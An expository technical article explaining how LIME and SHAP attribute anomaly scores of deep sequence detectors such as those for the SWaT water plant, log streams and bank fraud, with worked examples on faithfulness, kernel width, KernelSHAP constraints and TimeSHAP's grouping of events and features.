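# LIME and SHAP explanations of deep sequence anomaly detectors: faithfulness, stability and real-time cost

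## Sequence anomaly detectors and the question an explanation answers

Anomaly detection is the task of finding data that departs from normal behaviour. Often the data is a sequence, such as factory sensor readings, server log lines or bank account payments, and the order of the entries carries much of the information. Engineers increasingly use deep neural networks for this task because they can learn patterns over time without hand-written rules. The network reads a stretch of the sequence and returns a score, and a score above some threshold triggers an alert that doesn't include a reason. LIME and SHAP, two general-purpose methods for explaining a model's output, are widely used to supply one. What could count as a reason depends on what the detector computes, and sequence anomaly detectors can compute quite different things.

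### One window from a water plant

SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a scaled-down but working plant in Singapore that filters five gallons of water a minute. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran it continuously for eleven days. They let it work normally for seven days, then attacked it over the last four by hijacking data packets on its network and altering the values before they reached the controllers. A server logged 51 devices once a second, which gave 946,722 rows. They report 36 attacks, while iTrust, the research centre behind the plant, lists 41 on its *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page.

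Some of the devices are sensors, and the rest are actuators, namely pumps and valves. In their names, LIT stands for a level sensor, FIT for a flow meter, AIT for a chemical analyser, MV for a motorised valve and P for a pump. The first digit gives the treatment stage, from one to six, so LIT301 is the level sensor on the stage-three tank.

A detector scores one window at a time, which is a block of consecutive time steps with all their features. For SWaT, *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) uses ten-second windows and drops seven devices whose readings never changed, leaving 44 devices. Of these, 25 give continuous readings and take one column each. The other 19 have discrete states, such as open and closed, and each state gets its own column of zeros and ones, which adds 44 columns. Each window therefore has 69 features over 10 time steps, or 690 input cells.

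In the general notation of *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a window $W_t$ is a table of $w$ time steps by $d$ features, and a detector is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^{w\times d}\to\mathbb{R}$ that turns it into an anomaly score $s_t=f(W_t)$. Here $w=10$ and $d=69$. If the detector scores a new window every second, each window shares nine of its ten rows with the one before.

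### Three kinds of detector

Sequence anomaly detectors commonly use a few network designs. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and passes its internal state forward, so an early event can affect a late output. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory and learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to admit and what to output. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer parts, with gates that update or reset a single state. A Transformer processes all the steps together, without recurrence, and computes for each step how heavily to weigh every other. Any of these designs can be used in any of the detectors below, which differ in what the network learns to output.

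A reconstruction detector outputs a copy of its own input. The usual network is an autoencoder, which compresses the window into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the window from them. Engineers train it on normal data alone, a regime that Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, note also goes by the name of "zero-positive" learning. After training, the network copies familiar windows well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the anomaly score is the size of its mistake. For the SWaT window, 690 numbers go in, 690 come out, and the score is the mean squared difference:

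$$s=\frac{1}{690}\sum_{\tau=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{69}\left(x_{\tau j}-\hat{x}_{\tau j}\right)^2$$

where $x_{\tau j}$ is the observed value of feature $j$ at step $\tau$ and $\hat{x}_{\tau j}$ is the network's copy of it.

A prediction detector predicts the next event in a sequence from the recent ones. The best-known example for logs is *DeepLog*, by Du, Li and colleagues. It first reduces each log line to its log key, the fixed text that remains when the variable parts are removed. A line reporting that a virtual machine took 10 seconds to build has the same key as one reporting 12 seconds. An LSTM takes the $h$ most recent keys as input and outputs a probability for every possible next key. With $h=3$, the log $k_{22}, k_5, k_{11}, k_9$ yields one training example, with the first three keys as input and $k_9$ as the correct output. During monitoring, DeepLog ranks all the keys by probability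 and accepts the next key if it is among the top $g$. It accepts more than one key because several continuations can be equally normal. For example, a program that is trying to reach another machine may next log that it is waiting or that it has connected. If an entry passes this check, a second model checks the numbers in the line and the time since the previous entry.

The same scheme works for sensors. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control systems), trained LSTMs, GRUs and convolutional networks to forecast the next second of SWaT data from the preceding 50 seconds. Their anomaly score is the mean squared error between the forecast and the actual values.

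Supervised classification, unlike the other two approaches, needs labelled examples of the bad events. The network learns to output the probability that a sequence belongs to the bad class. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, used a GRU model of this kind that scores bank accounts for takeover fraud from their history of enrolments, logins and transactions. The SWaT detector of Franco de la Peña and colleagues is also a classifier. It is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the window both forwards and backwards, and it outputs the probability of an attack. Each training window carries the label of its final second. Fung and colleagues' objection to this approach in industrial plants is that attack data is rare and hard to generalise from.

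A high score from a classifier means that the window resembles the attacks or frauds in its training data, while a high score from either of the other two detectors means that the window is far from normal. Explaining a classifier's score therefore means identifying the inputs that made the window look like fraud, and explaining an autoencoder's score means identifying the inputs that made the window hard to reconstruct.

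### Threshold, alert and operator

Someone has to choose the score above which a detector raises an alert. The classifier on SWaT does so when the probability exceeds 0.5. Detectors that learn only from normal data have no natural midpoint, so engineers usually set the threshold from scores on normal data held back from training. Fung and colleagues set it at the 99.95th percentile for their deep networks. By construction, one normal window in 2,000 scores above that threshold, so a detector that scores a window every second would exceed it about 43 times in a day of normal operation. These crossings would tend to cluster because neighbouring windows overlap so much.

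An alert is a window whose score has passed the threshold. The person who receives it wants to know when the trouble began, which sensor or event is behind it, and what to do, but the alert alone provides none of this information. Han and colleagues contrast deep detectors with older rule-based ones, whose alert logs include detailed reasons. An operator who reads that a certain limit was exceeded at least knows where to look. Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems and heard complaints that false alarms sent operators on "wild goose chases" and that alerts came with too little context to trace a cause.

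The survey also asked participants to rate hypothetical explanations from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten sensors that misses the culprit 5% of the time averaged 4.29. A list of two that misses it 20% of the time averaged 2.86, and a list of all 34 sensors in the example, which cannot miss it, averaged 2.43. Seven people are too few to settle the ideal length, but the ratings make sense for someone who treats the list as a set of places to check. Several participants planned to use it that way, to choose follow-up tests or find the right page of a runbook. The operator therefore still has to decide what to do, though an explanation of the detector can help with the other two questions.

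### Attribution and three ways to judge it

Methods for producing such explanations differ in the access they need. A method with white-box access can use the network's internals, especially its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Black-box access only allows submitting a window and reading the score. Banks and their suppliers often have only black-box access. Bento and colleagues had to support many different deployments, some of which might expose the model only through an interface for requesting scores.

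The product in either case is an attribution, a number for each part of the input that tells how much that part contributed to the output. Mishra and colleagues define it for sensor data as a table of the same shape as the window, with an entry $\Phi_t(\tau,j)$ for feature $j$ at step $\tau$. Summing over the time steps gives one total per feature,

$$\phi_{t,j}=\sum_{\tau=1}^{w}\Phi_t(\tau,j),$$

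which bears on the question of which sensor. Summing over the features gives one total per time step, which bears on the question of when. LIME and SHAP arrive at their attributions by way of a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear model that they fit to imitate the detector around one input.

One measure of an attribution's quality is *faithfulness*, or how well it reflects what the detector computes. If an attribution gives most of the weight to LIT101, changing the LIT101 readings should move the score substantially, and changing a feature with no weight should hardly move it. Faithfulness concerns only the detector, so one can test it without inspecting the plant.

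*Root-cause accuracy* is how often the top-ranked parts are those that caused the anomaly in the monitored system. Mishra and colleagues measure it with Top-K recall, the share of the responsible sensors that appear among the $K$ highest attributions. If an attack hit two sensors and only one is in the top five, recall at five is one half. Computing this requires a record of the true cause that separates it from its consequences. In *Exathlon*, Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) disturbed jobs on a computing cluster and labelled the interval of each root cause separately from the longer interval of its effects. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke components of a storage system and labelled only those components' measurements as anomalous, even when the failure disturbed many others.

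*Stability* is how little the attribution changes when one explains the same alert again, or a nearly identical one. LIME and SHAP attributions can change between runs because both methods normally use a random sample of altered windows. An operator who requests an explanation twice and receives two different lists has reason to distrust both, even if one of them is good. Stability doesn't prove that an explanation is good, though, because a method that always listed the sensors in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable.

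### When a faithful explanation points to a symptom

An attribution can be faithful to a detector and still fail to identify the root cause of an anomaly. Goh and colleagues describe an attack in which they falsified the reading of LIT301 for seven minutes so that it showed a level of 1,100 millimetres. The controller's program responded to the apparent oversupply by running a pump to send water to the next stage, and the real level fell below its low mark. If a detector gives this window a high score because the pump runs at an unusual time, a faithful attribution ranks the pump first. That attribution correctly explains the score, but it directs the operator to a pump that is working as instructed instead of to the false reading that caused the anomaly.

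Delay makes this more likely. Fung and colleagues examine an attack on AIT504, an analyser that measures the salt left in the water after reverse osmosis. The attackers raised its reading, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The error on AIT504 alone was too small to push the total over the threshold, so the GRU detector raised its alert more than 100 seconds later, once the rest of the plant had responded and errors had built up elsewhere. The detector's input covers only 50 seconds, so the window no longer included the start of the attack, and an attribution confined to that window could not show when the attack began.

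Mishra and colleagues call the resulting mistake the "symptom-as-cause" trap. A result from Franco de la Peña and colleagues looks like an example. The first SWaT attack targeted MV101, the valve that lets water into the raw-water tank. Their variant of SHAP gave the largest share of the attribution to LIT101, the level of that tank, and the next largest to FIT101, the flow into it. One would expect both to change when somebody tampers with the valve. The ranking alone cannot show whether the network relied on the level and the flow, which would make the explanation faithful but unhelpful, or relied on the valve, which would make the explanation unfaithful. Telling these apart would require a separate test of faithfulness.

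An explanation can also identify the root cause without being faithful to the detector. For example, a procedure could ignore the detector and rank the sensors by how far each one is from its long-run average. Against crude attacks that push a single sensor to an extreme value, it might find the culprit quite often and so earn a high root-cause accuracy. That may be good enough for an operator in a hurry. It does not help an engineer who wants to know why the detector keeps raising false alarms, because a false alarm has no cause in the plant and the engineer needs an explanation of the detector's own behaviour.

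### The detector's own errors

Reconstruction and prediction detectors already contain a rudimentary explanation. Their score is an average of separate errors, and one can simply look at the errors before averaging them. For feature $j$ this is

$$s_j=(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2,$$

and the operator receives the features with the largest values. It costs nothing extra. The detector has computed these numbers in order to produce the score, so the ranking requires no further model runs, a model run being one evaluation of the detector on one window. Stanzione and colleagues describe both families of detector as inherently explainable. Any method that queries the detector hundreds or thousands of times for each alert has to offer something that this ranking does not.

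An explanation can add to the per-feature error, which shows where the prediction and the reading disagree but not which inputs caused the disagreement. A forecasting network predicts the pump's state from the recent history of every device, so if a false level reading spoils the prediction, the large error appears at the pump. The network also has errors only for the one second it predicts, and these don't show which earlier seconds mattered. DeepLog provides even less detail, since it identifies the improbable log entry but not which preceding entries made it improbable. A classifier has no per-feature error at all. The fraud model returns a single probability, and anyone with only black-box access has to change the input and watch the score to find out what produced it.

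## How LIME and SHAP fit an explanation to one alert

LIME and SHAP both switch off parts of an alert, run the detector on what is left, and summarise the resulting scores in a formula that assigns one number to each part. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They also pointed out that LIME and five other methods of the time produce the same kind of formula.

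To write it down, divide the alert into $m$ units, where a unit is whatever the method switches on or off as a whole. A coalition is a set of units that keep their observed values while replacement values stand in for the rest. It can be written as a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with $z_j=1$ if unit $j$ is on. Let $v(z)$ be the detector's score for the altered input. The surrogate is then

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j z_j,$$

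and the numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ are the attribution. The formula is additive, meaning that unit $j$ adds the same amount $\phi_j$ whatever else is present. Deep sequence detectors don't generally behave like this, because engineers choose them precisely for their ability to pick up combinations and orderings. LIME and SHAP differ mainly in how they choose the numbers when no choice fits.

### Three events and eight scores

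Take a bank account whose recent history contains a password change, a login and a transfer. Suppose a fraud detector gives a coalition 2 points if it contains the transfer and 12 more if it contains all three events. Any transfer raises the score a little, and the full sequence, which looks like an account takeover, raises it a lot. With three events there are $2^3=8$ coalitions:

| Events kept | none | password | login | transfer | password + login | password + transfer | login + transfer | all three |
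|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The alert scores 14 and the empty coalition scores 0. Of those 14 points, 12 come from an interaction, an effect that a combination of units has but none of them has alone. The password change adds 12 points to a login and a transfer together, but nothing to an empty history, a login alone or a transfer alone. No additive formula can reproduce this table, because $\phi_{\text{password}}$ has to be a single number.

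### LIME step by step

Someone first has to choose the units. Ribeiro and colleagues used words for text and patches of similar pixels for images. LIME cuts a time series into fragments of fixed size, according to *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022). In the fraud example, each event is a unit.

LIME then draws random coalitions. In the original paper, it draws the number of units to keep and then picks which ones. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image software, which instead keeps each unit with probability one half and draws 1,000 coalitions by default. With many units, this method rarely produces anything close to the original. If the units were the 44 SWaT devices, about 95% of the coalitions would keep between 16 and 28 of them, and a coalition that kept at least 40 would turn up about once in 117 million draws. LIME would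 therefore sample almost only windows with about half the devices replaced.

For each coalition, LIME builds the altered window by putting replacement values, such as training averages, where the missing units were. It runs the detector on this window and records the score. It also gives the window a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

$$\pi(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1},z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

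Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the list of all ones, which represents the unaltered alert, $D$ is a distance between the two lists, and $\nu$ is the kernel width. A small width makes the weights fall off quickly as more units are removed, while a very large one makes them nearly equal.

With $n$ coalitions scored and weighted, LIME finds the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\Big(v(z_i)-\phi_0-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\Omega(\phi).$$

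The sum is a weighted least-squares loss, so an error on a window close to the alert counts more than the same error on a distant one. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to allow at most $K$ non-zero coefficients because nobody can read an explanation with hundreds of entries. Finding the best $K$ units exactly is too slow, so they select units with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the model on the selected units by least squares. The default image software uses a ridge penalty on the squared coefficients, which shrinks them but rarely makes any exactly zero.

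The last step is to read off the coefficients. A positive $\phi_j$ means that, in the surrogate, keeping unit $j$ raises the anomaly score.

The fraud alert is small enough to fit by hand, using all eight coalitions with equal weights and no penalty. Because this set is balanced, each event's coefficient is the average score with the event minus the average score without it. The four coalitions containing the password change average $(0+0+2+14)/4=4$, and the four without it average $(0+0+2+2)/4=1$, so its coefficient is 3. The login also gets 3. Coalitions with the transfer average 5 and those without it average 0, so the transfer gets 5. The average prediction must equal the average score of 2.5, so the intercept is $2.5-(3+3+5)/2=-3$.

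This surrogate predicts $-3+3+3+5=8$ for the alert, which actually scores 14, and this is its largest error on any of the eight coalitions. $R^2$ measures the overall fit, and is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. The squared errors over the eight coalitions add up to 72, and the squared deviations of the scores from their average add up to 158, so $R^2=1-72/158\approx0.54$. The surrogate therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in the score.

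### What the kernel width changes

Equal weights correspond to a very wide kernel. Narrowing the kernel concentrates the fit on coalitions missing only one event. The table below gives the results for the same alert with all eight coalitions and no penalty. The middle row uses the image software's default, a width of 0.25 with cosine distance. Coalitions missing zero, one, two and three events then get weights of 1, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003.

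| Kernel | Password | Login | Transfer | Intercept | Prediction at the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 3 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 8 |
| Image default | 6.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | −10.6 | 11.1 |
| Narrow limit | 12 | 12 | 14 | −24 | 14 |

For the same alert and detector, the password change gets anywhere from 3 to 12 points, depending on the kernel width. In the narrow limit, each coefficient is the drop in score from removing that event alone. Removing the password change takes the score from 14 to 2, so its coefficient is 12. The three drops add up to 38, far more than the alert's own score, because losing any one event removes the same 12 points. A wide kernel instead gives each event's average effect over all possible histories, most of which don't contain the other two events. Both are reasonable measures, but an operator who receives the coefficients without the kernel width can't tell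 which one they are.

A narrow kernel can also reduce every coefficient to zero. Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, trained on a public dataset of wines. The default kernel width of 0.75 gave an ordinary explanation. Widening the kernel to 100 changed the order of the features, and narrowing it to 0.1 set every coefficient to zero. At that width, almost all of the weight sits on the unaltered input, which alone carries no information about what happens when something changes. The narrow limit in the fraud example exists only because the fit has no penalty. With a ridge penalty, the coalitions that carry the information eventually weigh so little that the penalty drives all the coefficients to zero.

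S-LIME removes units partially, fading each one towards its replacement value. The width controls how far each unit fades, so a narrow setting still produces informative inputs. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of the score with respect to the fading. This works for sensor readings but not for text, because a word can't be partly removed. The same limitation seems to apply to log entries and logins.

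### What theory says about LIME's coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied the version for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into four bins instead of switching features on and off. It samples new values from all the bins and records only whether each value lands in the same bin as the original. They found that for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise.

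The constant of proportionality differs between features and can be zero, so LIME can misstate a feature's importance or miss it entirely. They tested the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with eight further features that have no effect. The two active features matter equally, but at a kernel width of 1 LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53 the second coefficient vanished. In their formula, the coefficient is the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the explained point's bin and its weighted average outside it. At certain widths these two averages are equal, and the feature disappears from the explanation even if its slope is steep. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained point is generally not zero, even with unlimited samples and a linear model.

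*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a more general analysis that covers the default software and many non-linear models. Features that the model does not use still get an attribution of zero. LIME's explanations are also linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The score of a reconstruction or prediction detector is an average of separate errors, so its attribution is the average of the attributions of the individual errors, provided that LIME is run without feature selection.

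Garreau and Mardaoui's results concern the on/off version and therefore apply more directly to sequences. For a very wide kernel and many samples they derive

$$\phi_j=2\big(\mathbb{E}[v(z)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[v(z)]\big),$$

which for the password change gives $2\times(4-2.5)=3$, as it should. They also consider a model that outputs 1 only if $p$ particular units are all present, and find that each of these gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. Runs of the actual software on an image of a handwritten digit agreed. For the fraud alert, $p=3$ and the interaction is worth 12, so each event gets $12/4=3$, and the transfer's own 2 points bring it to 5.

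The formula gives very small coefficients when a detector responds to a long pattern. If an alert depends on ten log entries all being present, each entry gets $1/512$ of the effect, and all ten together get about 2%, because random coalitions almost never contain the whole pattern. With a limited number of samples, noise could easily hide coefficients this small.

### Shapley values

SHAP starts from a rule for dividing credit that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for players who earn something jointly. The units are the players and the score is what they earn. Suppose the units join one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the change in score when it joins. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all of them. For three events there are six:

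| Order of joining | Password | Login | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| password, login, transfer | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| password, transfer, login | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| login, password, transfer | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| login, transfer, password | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| transfer, password, login | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| transfer, login, password | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The event that arrives last collects the 12 points, and each event is last in a third of the orders, so the interaction contributes 4 points to each. The transfer's own 2 points raise it to 6. In general, writing $S$ for the set of units that have joined before unit $j$,

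$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\Big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of all units and $|S|$ is the number in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the units in $S$ come before $j$.

The equal-weight LIME fit also averages these changes, but over coalitions instead of orders. The password change could join four coalitions and adds 12 points to only one of them, the login with the transfer, so its average is $12/4=3$. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value.

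Four properties make Shapley values attractive as explanations. The values add up to the difference between the alert's score and the empty coalition's score, here $4+4+6=14$. Two units that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares, as the password change and the login do. A unit that never changes the score gets zero. If the detector changes so that a unit's contribution to every coalition stays the same or grows, the unit's share cannot fall, which is called consistency.

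Lundberg and Lee use this list to argue for SHAP. They claim that only one additive attribution satisfies the exact sum and consistency and also gives zero to units missing from the original input, so any other method, including LIME, must violate at least one of these conditions. Van Batenburg (2025) corrects this argument in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Lundberg and Lee left out equal treatment because they thought it followed from consistency, but van Batenburg constructs a counterexample that amounts to using one fixed order of joining. In the fraud example, the order password, transfer, login gives 0, 2 and 12 points. These add up to 14 and satisfy consistency, but the login gets 12 and the password change gets none, although the two are interchangeable. The uniqueness result holds once equal treatment is restored as a condition. Van Batenburg also corrects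 the weights in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula, which don't produce the right total.

Uniqueness is a strong argument for Shapley values if one wants an additive attribution with these properties, but it does not establish whether an additive attribution is appropriate. It also assumes that $v$ has already been chosen, which includes defining what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes that definition as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods.

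### KernelSHAP

Computing Shapley values from the formula requires the score of every coalition. Three events need 8 scores, but 44 devices would need about 17.6 trillion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, avoids this by turning the calculation into a regression like LIME's. They showed that weighted least squares returns exactly the Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and each coalition has the weight

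$$\pi(z)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of units that are on and $\binom{m}{|z|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size.

This weight is highest for the smallest and largest coalitions, so it does not measure closeness to the alert. With ten units, a coalition that keeps one unit and a coalition that keeps nine both have a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has about 0.0014. Small and large coalitions are both needed because the Shapley value depends on what a unit does almost alone and on what it adds when nearly all the others are present. LIME's default image kernel does measure closeness, and would give a weight of 0.98 to a coalition with nine of the ten units and 0.02 to a coalition with one.

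For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error there, however small, would make the total infinitely large, and the surrogate therefore has to match both scores exactly. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write this as two constraints on the regression:

$$\phi_0=v(\mathbf{0}),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j=v(\mathbf{1})-v(\mathbf{0}).$$

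In practice, the software runs the detector on both inputs, sets the intercept to the first score, and expresses one coefficient in terms of the others so that the total is always correct. It then fits the remaining coefficients to the partial coalitions by least squares.

In the fraud example all six partial coalitions have the same weight, $2/(3\times1\times2)=1/3$, so KernelSHAP differs from the equal-weight LIME fit only in having to match the two ends. The intercept must be 0 and the shares must total 14. The password change and the login are interchangeable, so call their share $a$, which leaves $14-2a$ for the transfer. The squared errors on the six partial coalitions then add up to

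$$6a^2+(12-2a)^2+2(12-a)^2.$$

Setting the derivative, $24a-96$, to zero gives $a=4$, and the shares are again 4, 4 and 6.

With more units, KernelSHAP fits the same regression to a random sample of coalitions, so the shares are estimates. Covert and Lee prove that these converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows. The total is exact at any sample size because the constraint applies to every sample. An explanation from too few model runs can therefore have badly wrong shares that still add up to the correct total.

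Mathematicians studied such regressions in game theory well before SHAP, and Covert and Lee note that other weights lead to other known ways of dividing credit. Van Batenburg gives a full proof for the Shapley weights. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley values geometrically as a projection of the score function onto the additive functions that satisfy the exact-sum condition. The projection finds the nearest such function, which can still differ greatly from the detector's scores.

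### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

KernelSHAP needs only black-box access, but approximations that use white-box access need less computation. Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the input and on a reference input, compares each neuron's activity in the two runs, and passes the differences backwards from the output to the inputs. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network, where exact solutions are available, and combines them backwards, layer by layer. This approximation treats the input features as independent and the network's non-linear parts as linear.

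GradientSHAP picks random points on the lines between the window and reference windows from a background set, computes the gradient of the score at each point, multiplies it by the difference between the window and the reference, and averages the results. It is closely related to integrated gradients, which follows a single line from one reference. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, when the model is smooth enough, LIME's coefficient for an image patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients over the pixels in the patch. A bank with only black-box access to the model cannot use DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP.

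### Adding up and fitting well

The SHAP explanation of the fraud alert adds up to 14, and the LIME explanation misses by 6. It's tempting to conclude that SHAP describes the detector better. The predictions of the two surrogates on all eight coalitions show otherwise:

| Events kept | none | password | login | transfer | password + login | password + transfer | login + transfer | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
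| Detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| LIME, equal weights | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| SHAP | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

SHAP's explanation matches the detector's score when no events or all events are present, but it is off by 4 points for each single event and 8 for each pair. Its squared errors total 240, against 72 for LIME. The squared deviations of the detector's scores from their average of 2.5 total only 158, so SHAP's $R^2$ is about −0.52, and guessing 2.5 every time would predict the scores better.

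The Shapley values are still correct, since 4, 4 and 6 are the averages over the six orders. But the exact total comes from a constraint that KernelSHAP imposes on every detector, additive or not, so it isn't evidence that an additive description is adequate. LIME's fit has no such constraint and can miss the alert's score, which is at least a visible sign that something is wrong.

Both methods spread the 12 points that belong to a combination over single events, which loses information. Suppose a second detector simply adds 4 points for a password change, 4 for a login and 6 for a transfer. It also gives the account 14 points, and its Shapley values are also 4, 4 and 6. Now suppose the threshold is 9, and the bank learns that the customer changed the password in a branch, so this event can be disregarded. The second detector's score falls to 10 and the alert stands. The original detector's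 score falls to 2 and the alert disappears. The operator can't tell from the SHAP explanations which will happen, because they are identical for the two alerts. An engineer who reads "password change: 4 points" might also reasonably conclude that the original detector adds points for a password change alone, which it doesn't.

Without a penalty, LIME would also give 4, 4 and 6 for the additive detector, with an intercept of 0, at any kernel width. This is because least squares recovers an additive function exactly, whatever the weights. So if LIME and SHAP use the same units and replacement values, with enough samples and no penalty, a disagreement between them is a sign of interactions. In ordinary use the settings differ as well, and disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations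 of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

A more direct check is to report how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in the original paper that a sparse linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the fit on the sampled coalitions and showing it to the user, which requires no further model runs. For two wines that Gaudel and colleagues examined, the $R^2$ of the LIME surrogate did not exceed 0.6 at any width. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists unhelpful samples, badly chosen features and an overly simple surrogate among the possible causes of a poor fit. Even a good fit only covers changes that the units can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, a decision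 that no selection of patches can explain. An explanation in terms of single sensors would probably fail in much the same way for a detector that responds to a slight drift in every sensor at once.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add interactions to the surrogate in *PolySHAP*, which extends KernelSHAP with terms for groups of units that count only when the whole group is present. For the fraud alert, a surrogate with a term for all three events fits every coalition exactly, with 2 points for the transfer and 12 for the group. They prove that dividing each group's points equally among its members recovers the Shapley values, here $12/3=4$ for each event plus 2 for the transfer. They added the group terms to estimate Shapley values more accurately, which the terms did in their experiments, so PolySHAP divides these terms into individual shares before it returns a result.

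An operator might prefer to see the interaction terms separately, but their number grows quickly. For 44 devices there are 946 pairs and 13,244 groups of three, and the regression needs more scored coalitions than it has coefficients. Including all the pairs would take about a thousand model runs per alert, and adding the groups of three would bring the total to more than 14,000. The fraud detector's interaction involves three events, so a surrogate limited to pairs would still miss it.

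## Grouping time steps, sensors and events before fitting

LIME and SHAP work badly on sequences with the simplest choice of units, one per cell. A SWaT window has 690 cells and therefore $2^{690}$ possible coalitions, so a few thousand samples cover almost none of them. Altering a single cell also seldom changes the score much. Both methods rely on the score changing noticeably when they alter a relevant unit, and *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) argues that in a long time series this requires altering groups of time points instead of single ones. Most versions of LIME and SHAP for sequences therefore group cells into events, sensors or stretches of time before fitting the surrogate.

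### Detectors that carry a memory

A recurrent detector can score a bank account one event at a time, with only its internal state representing the earlier events. When applied to the detector's current input, KernelSHAP changes the features of the newest event but not the state. For the fraud alert that scored 14, the state would still reflect the password change and the login, whatever KernelSHAP changed in the input. Replacing the transfer lowers the score from 14 to 0, so KernelSHAP divides all 14 points among the transfer's features and attributes none to the earlier events.

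As a remedy, Bento and colleagues consider treating the internal state as an extra unit and replacing it as a whole. The fraud alert then has two units and four coalitions, which score 0 with neither unit, 0 with the internal state alone, 2 with the transfer alone and 14 with both. The internal state gets $(0+12)/2=6$ points and the transfer gets $(2+14)/2=8$. This is better, but the 6 points cover the account's entire history, so an analyst can't tell whether they come from the password change or from something months ago.

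TimeSHAP, Bento and colleagues' own method, alters events anywhere in the sequence and runs the network over the whole altered history, so the network's memory changes too. For the fraud alert, it would return the event-level Shapley values of 4, 4 and 6.

The SWaT classifier avoids this problem because it takes the full ten-second window as input and KernelSHAP can alter every cell in it, but the number of cells makes the explanation difficult.

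### Rows, columns and cells

TimeSHAP, published in 2021, arranges a sequence as a table $X$ with one row for each of $d$ features and one column for each of $l$ events. A second table $B$ of the same size holds the replacement values, which are the features' averages in the training data. To explain features, TimeSHAP switches whole rows on and off, and to explain events it switches whole columns:

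$$h^{f}(z)=D_zX+(I-D_z)B,\qquad h^{e}(z)=XD_z+B(I-D_z).$$

Here $D_z$ is the diagonal matrix of the coalition's ones and zeros, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $D_z$ selects rows when it is on the left and columns when it is on the right. The rest of the method is KernelSHAP. The full and empty coalitions are the same for features and events, so both sets of shares add up to the same total.

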